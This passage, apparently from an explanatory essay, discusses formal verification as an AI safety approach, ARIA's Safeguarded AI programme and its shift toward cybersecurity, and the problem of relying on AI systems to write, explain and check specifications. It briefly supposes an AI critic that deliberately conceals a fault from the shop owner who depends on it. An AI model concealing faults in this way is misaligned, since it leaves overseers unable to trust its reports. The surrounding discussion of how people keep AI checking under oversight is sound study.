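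Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for property-based testing, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit so that people can inspect them. That is an advantage, but explicit assumptions can still be false. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not merely practical.

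Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree less than their titles suggest. Ammann thinks the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, but a better fit for power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

The largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple started it, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in physical systems, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such a gatekeeper. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

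ARIA also cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI, and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the agency has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing describes funding of £2.5–3.5 million per team to build security-critical software.

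ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics' arguments. Still, the change moves the programme from systems that require someone to model the physical world to systems where most of what must be modelled is other software. It also leaves the question of how to specify harm largely as it was in 2024. Ammann's plan includes work on how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable, since a verifier cannot decide that for them.

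### When AI writes, explains and checks the specification

Suppose the shop owner can't read formal notation. One AI writes the specification, a second explains it in English, and a third confirms that the explanation is accurate. The owner now depends on the third AI, and adding a fourth to check it would only shift that dependence to the fourth. *SWE-Proof* uses a panel of AI auditors as its last check and acknowledges that the panel's verdicts on the specifications are evidence, not proof.

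The usual reply is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the answer to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. This is true of proofs, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no person could have found or would want to read, so the regress ends there.

A reading of a specification can only partly be checked like a proof. In the workflow that *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes, people question the system and it answers with evidence that the kernel has checked. For example, if the owner asks whether the program could delete a customer who paid for something last week, the system can prove that the specification allows it. The owner then has to trust only the translation of one short question, rather than the AI's summary of the specification. If the question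 names a customer, Ann, and gives the actual dates of her last login and payment, there is little to mistranslate.

But the owner has to think of the question. "Is there anything else here I would object to?" can't be stated formally, because the answer depends on what the owner wants. If a critic answers "yes", it can show a case that the owner can judge without trusting the critic. If it answers "no", it has no case to show, and it may have searched well, misunderstood the shop, or deliberately concealed a fault.

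Ammann therefore treats the value of AI help as an open question that depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the models are, and advises against letting AI build world models without human experts. Using several critics from different developers is safer than using one, because a single honest objection is enough to reveal a problem, but at least one critic must be able to detect it. All four of Zietsman's models missed the medical-coding rule. A fifth similar model would probably have missed it too, and the hospital would have needed someone to supply the published guidelines.
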